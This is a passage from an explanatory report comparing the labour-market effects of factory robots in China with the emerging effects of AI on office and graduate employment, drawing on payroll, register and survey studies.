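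That result is much better than any in the Dongguan evidence, though people who sign up for a course may be more determined than those who don't. Most of the gain came from moving into occupations less exposed to AI rather than from learning to work with it, so the courses did not give most people the kind of promotion Foxconn promised its assemblers.

### Counting jobs and people

Counts of jobs lost to AI will also be unreliable, because the causes of the problem have little to do with the technology. Foxconn's Kunshan site lost 60,000 people while the city's laptop orders collapsed, and Dongguan's total of 200,000 replaced workers may be largely a sum of forecasts by firms applying for subsidies.

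Careful researchers repeat such figures too. Giuntella and colleagues wrote in their introduction that Zhejiang province replaced two million workers with robots between 2013 and 2015. All of China had 339,970 robots in 2016, so even if all of them had been in Zhejiang, each would have had to replace about six workers. Firms in Guangdong estimated that a typical robot system could replace 4.2 workers. The two million may include workers replaced by other kinds of machines, or it may be wrong.

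Claims about AI are harder to check than claims about robots. A visitor could count the 60 robot arms in Everwin's polishing workshop, but can't see how much of a customer-service department's work AI does. Some employers, such as Salesforce, also sell the technology that they credit with their job cuts, which gives them a reason to overstate its role. In China, employers have a reason to understate it, because recent rulings mean that an employer that blames AI for a dismissal may have to pay double severance.

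Surveys that ask employees whether AI saves them time or makes them anxious leave out people who have lost their jobs, as Wu and Sun's survey of factory workers did. Graduates who never got a job are even harder to find than dismissed assemblers. Lodefalk and colleagues point out that many have not worked long enough to qualify for unemployment insurance, so they may not appear in benefit records either.

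Registers that cover the whole population can show what happens to people who leave an occupation or never enter it. Finnish researchers used them to follow people who left Nokia, and Sweden and Denmark have similar records. The United States relies mostly on payroll and résumé data, which show that young people are missing from certain jobs but not always what they are doing instead.

### Who is likely to lose

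People with little schooling lost the most jobs to robots because robots did manual work. AI reads, writes, calculates and codes. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* cites an index in which highly educated, well-paid office occupations are the most exposed to AI, and studies of Latin America found the same pattern. Job losses from AI should therefore fall on people with more education than the assemblers had.

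AI's effects on jobs will not be limited to graduates, as the clerks and cashiers in the American training data show. Meng and Chen cite a comparison that found weaker employment among young Americans both with and without degrees. Among graduates, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that juniors from mid-ranked universities suffered the largest relative declines, while those from the most and least prestigious universities did better.

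Robots and AI also seem to affect workers differently by age and sex. In Chinese cities that gained robots, employment fell most among people aged 45 to 59, and more among men than women. AI has so far affected mainly people in their early twenties. In Sweden, employment in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by about 1.6 percent among young women and 0.7 percent among young men. About two-fifths of this gap arose because young women more often do jobs such as payroll administration, where 82 percent of staff are women. The rest of the gap is less certain, because the group used as a benchmark for young men was shrinking.

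Experience explains much of the contrast. In Dongguan, robots replaced skills that veterans had spent months or years learning, such as cutting the holes in a bicycle helmet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge learned from books and courses, and complements knowledge that comes from practice. Their payroll data fit this, since experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that depend on practical knowledge. But practical knowledge protects workers only as long as AI can't replace it, just as the helmet cutters' skill protected them only until a machine could copy it.

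### Shortages, demand and other jobs

Guangdong's factories were so short of workers that people whose jobs disappeared could often find others. Young office workers in the United States have no similar labor shortage to protect them. At the firms in the ADP payroll data, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 was about 2 percent lower in June 2026 than in November 2022, while the number aged 35 to 40 had grown by 11 percent. Employers may still be short of experienced staff, which would help people who already have a career.

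Growing demand might protect office workers better than it protected assemblers, because assembly labour is a small part of a phone's price. In the earlier invented example, robots cut the cost of assembling a phone in China from $12 to $8. Saving 1 percent on a $400 phone would win few extra orders, but each phone needs only half as much labour. Robots alone could hardly have created enough demand to keep everyone employed.

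Wages make up far more of the cost of office services than of assembled electronics. Suppose they account for 70 percent of a call centre's costs, and AI halves the labour needed per call at little expense. The price could fall by 35 percent. The call centre would then have to sell twice as many calls to keep all its staff in work.

Whether companies would buy more of a service if it became cheaper depends on the service. A company might start to offer phone support to customers who now get none. But a firm with 500 employees needs 500 payslips a month, however cheap they become. The outsourcing industry in the Philippines has kept growing, but its trade association now expects far fewer jobs in 2028 than it once did.

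Service jobs are a more useful comparison than farmland, which was a poor fallback even for migrant workers and which most office workers outside China don't have. Wu and Sun argue that a job is more painful to lose when it is hard to replace, and give the example of a unionised American car worker, who would lose more than a shop worker. An assembler who becomes a delivery driver may earn about as much as before, but a payroll administrator who does the same may lose pay, benefits and regular hours.

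Office workers have been able to change jobs so far, but many of the Danish chatbot users who changed occupation moved into IT support and clerical work, which AI can increasingly do.

The jobs least exposed to AI may still be at risk from other machines. The American trainees least exposed to AI had worked as movers, packagers and industrial truck drivers. In Guangdong, driverless carts and forklifts were taking over some of that work before the pandemic.

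### Hours, injuries and speed

Workers in Chinese cities with many robots work longer hours for lower hourly pay, perhaps partly because they make up for lost pay with overtime. Most office workers earn a salary and cannot do that. In Denmark, the pay and hours of workers who used chatbots did not measurably change.

The Danish figures cover only recorded hours, however, so they would miss a salaried worker who answers emails at night. Freelancers are closer to the factory case because they set their own hours and compete on price. They could plausibly work longer to make up for lower fees, but nobody has shown that they do. The Chinese result for pay is also one of the weaker findings about robots, so there is little to carry over.

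The fall in injuries has no close equivalent with AI. The research summarised by VoxChina found that robots prevented accidents mainly by making existing jobs safer, and typing carries little risk of injury. The most similar finding is from customer support, where an AI assistant improved agents' interactions with customers. Mental strain is more likely to carry over, because workers can fear losing their jobs to AI as well as to robots, though the measured effect on Chinese factory workers was small.

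The technologies differ most in how companies adopt them. When Wu and Sun did their research, production at most of the sites they visited was "semi-automatic at best". One factory ran a fully automated line beside a line of people who made the same product. Factories had to buy and install every robot and reprogram it for the next product model, and some of Foxconn's robots reportedly broke down too often to be useful. A company can give an AI tool to 10,000 employees in a day, and the software can improve without anyone replacing a machine.

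Offices have other reasons to adopt AI slowly. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) attributes the modest effects measured so far to the need to reorganise work and to uneven adoption. These obstacles probably delay job losses by years, but they are unlikely to delay adoption for as long as flat cables delayed the automation of phone assembly, because managers can remove many of them without an engineering breakthrough.

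Robot production is also growing. The Star reports that Chinese factories made nearly 370,000 industrial robots in the first half of 2025, up 35.6 percent from a year earlier. The official statistics behind this figure seem to define robots more broadly than the International Federation of Robotics does.

### Is the factory record too mild a guide?

People who expect AI to eliminate many jobs can accept the evidence from factories and still doubt that it applies to AI. A robot does a few fixed tasks, so the person it replaces can usually do other work that it can't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues credit this versatility with keeping employment and wages up through earlier waves of technology. Workers have less of that protection if AI can also do the other work.

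In an invented city, 100 office workers lose their jobs and look for work in four occupations, each of which normally has 30 vacancies. A machine that halves hiring in one occupation leaves enough openings for everyone, but an AI that halves it in three does not:

| | Normal vacancies | Machine affects one occupation | AI affects three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Office administration | 30 | 30 | 15 |
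| Insurance sales | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Food delivery | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 120 | 105 | 75 |

With the AI, at least 25 of the 100 find no job, and they also compete with anyone who loses a job in the other two affected occupations. When Wu and Sun asked migrant workers in Guangdong what they would do if a machine replaced them, insurance sales was one of the alternatives they mentioned.

AI can also spread faster than robots, because many companies can run the same AI model at once, while a robot can work in only one factory at a time. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) cites this difference as a reason not to assume that estimates of what robots did to jobs and wages will apply to AI.

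Sceptics reply that people made similar claims about robots. Terry Gou set a target of a million robots at Foxconn, but the company had about 40,000 two years after the deadline. A manager in Guangdong, quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, said that "Robots did achieve something, but something much smaller than we expected." Electronic devices had become more delicate, so assembling them took extra human labour. Offices may also need extra labour if AI produces more documents that people have to check. Some Danish workers had already taken on checking AI output as a new task.

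Hosseini and Lichtinger were surprised that junior hiring fell so soon after ChatGPT's release, since automation usually takes longer to affect jobs. They suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to do soon. If firms expected too much of AI, some of those jobs could come back.

The best answer to the sceptics is that Gou's robots failed for reasons that do not apply to software, such as being unable to insert cables reliably. By METR's measure, the tasks AI can complete have been doubling in length every few months, so an AI announcement that is premature today may be accurate in a year or two.

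Most studies have found no clear fall in employment in occupations exposed to AI, but people had used AI too little for those studies to settle much. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, report that employed Americans spent 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026. In one of the comparisons they re-examined, workers saved about 0.36 hours for every hour they spent using AI.

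If employers had cut jobs to match all the time AI saved, an occupation that used AI for a tenth of its hours would have lost about 3.5 percent of its jobs. The employment data were consistent with a loss of up to 3.8 percent, so they could not rule out that all of the saved time had become job losses, or that none of it had. The calculation assumes that AI use rises in proportion to exposure to AI, which nobody has confirmed.

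Others think the factory findings are too pessimistic a guide to AI. Robots made experienced workers' skills less valuable, whereas AI assistants help beginners most. The economist David Autor has suggested that AI might therefore reverse the long shift of jobs towards the top and bottom of the pay scale.

The evidence on whether AI helps beginners is mixed. Beginners who work faster are more useful to an employer, but the employer may need fewer of them. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that after 2023, tasks exposed to AI became less common in junior job advertisements at firms that had adopted AI. They found little sign that juniors were taking over work that senior staff used to do, which juniors would need to do to move up.

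The factory record probably understates the effect AI will have on jobs. AI lacks, or has less of, several things that softened the effect of robots, including labour shortages, unreliable hardware and the narrow range of tasks that robots could do. The sceptics' best evidence comes from years when AI did only a small part of anyone's work. But the pessimists' most serious argument depends on AI reducing hiring in many occupations at once, including the ones that displaced people turn to. An early sign would be falling employment among experienced workers across several kinds of office work. The American payroll data showed no such fall through June 2026.
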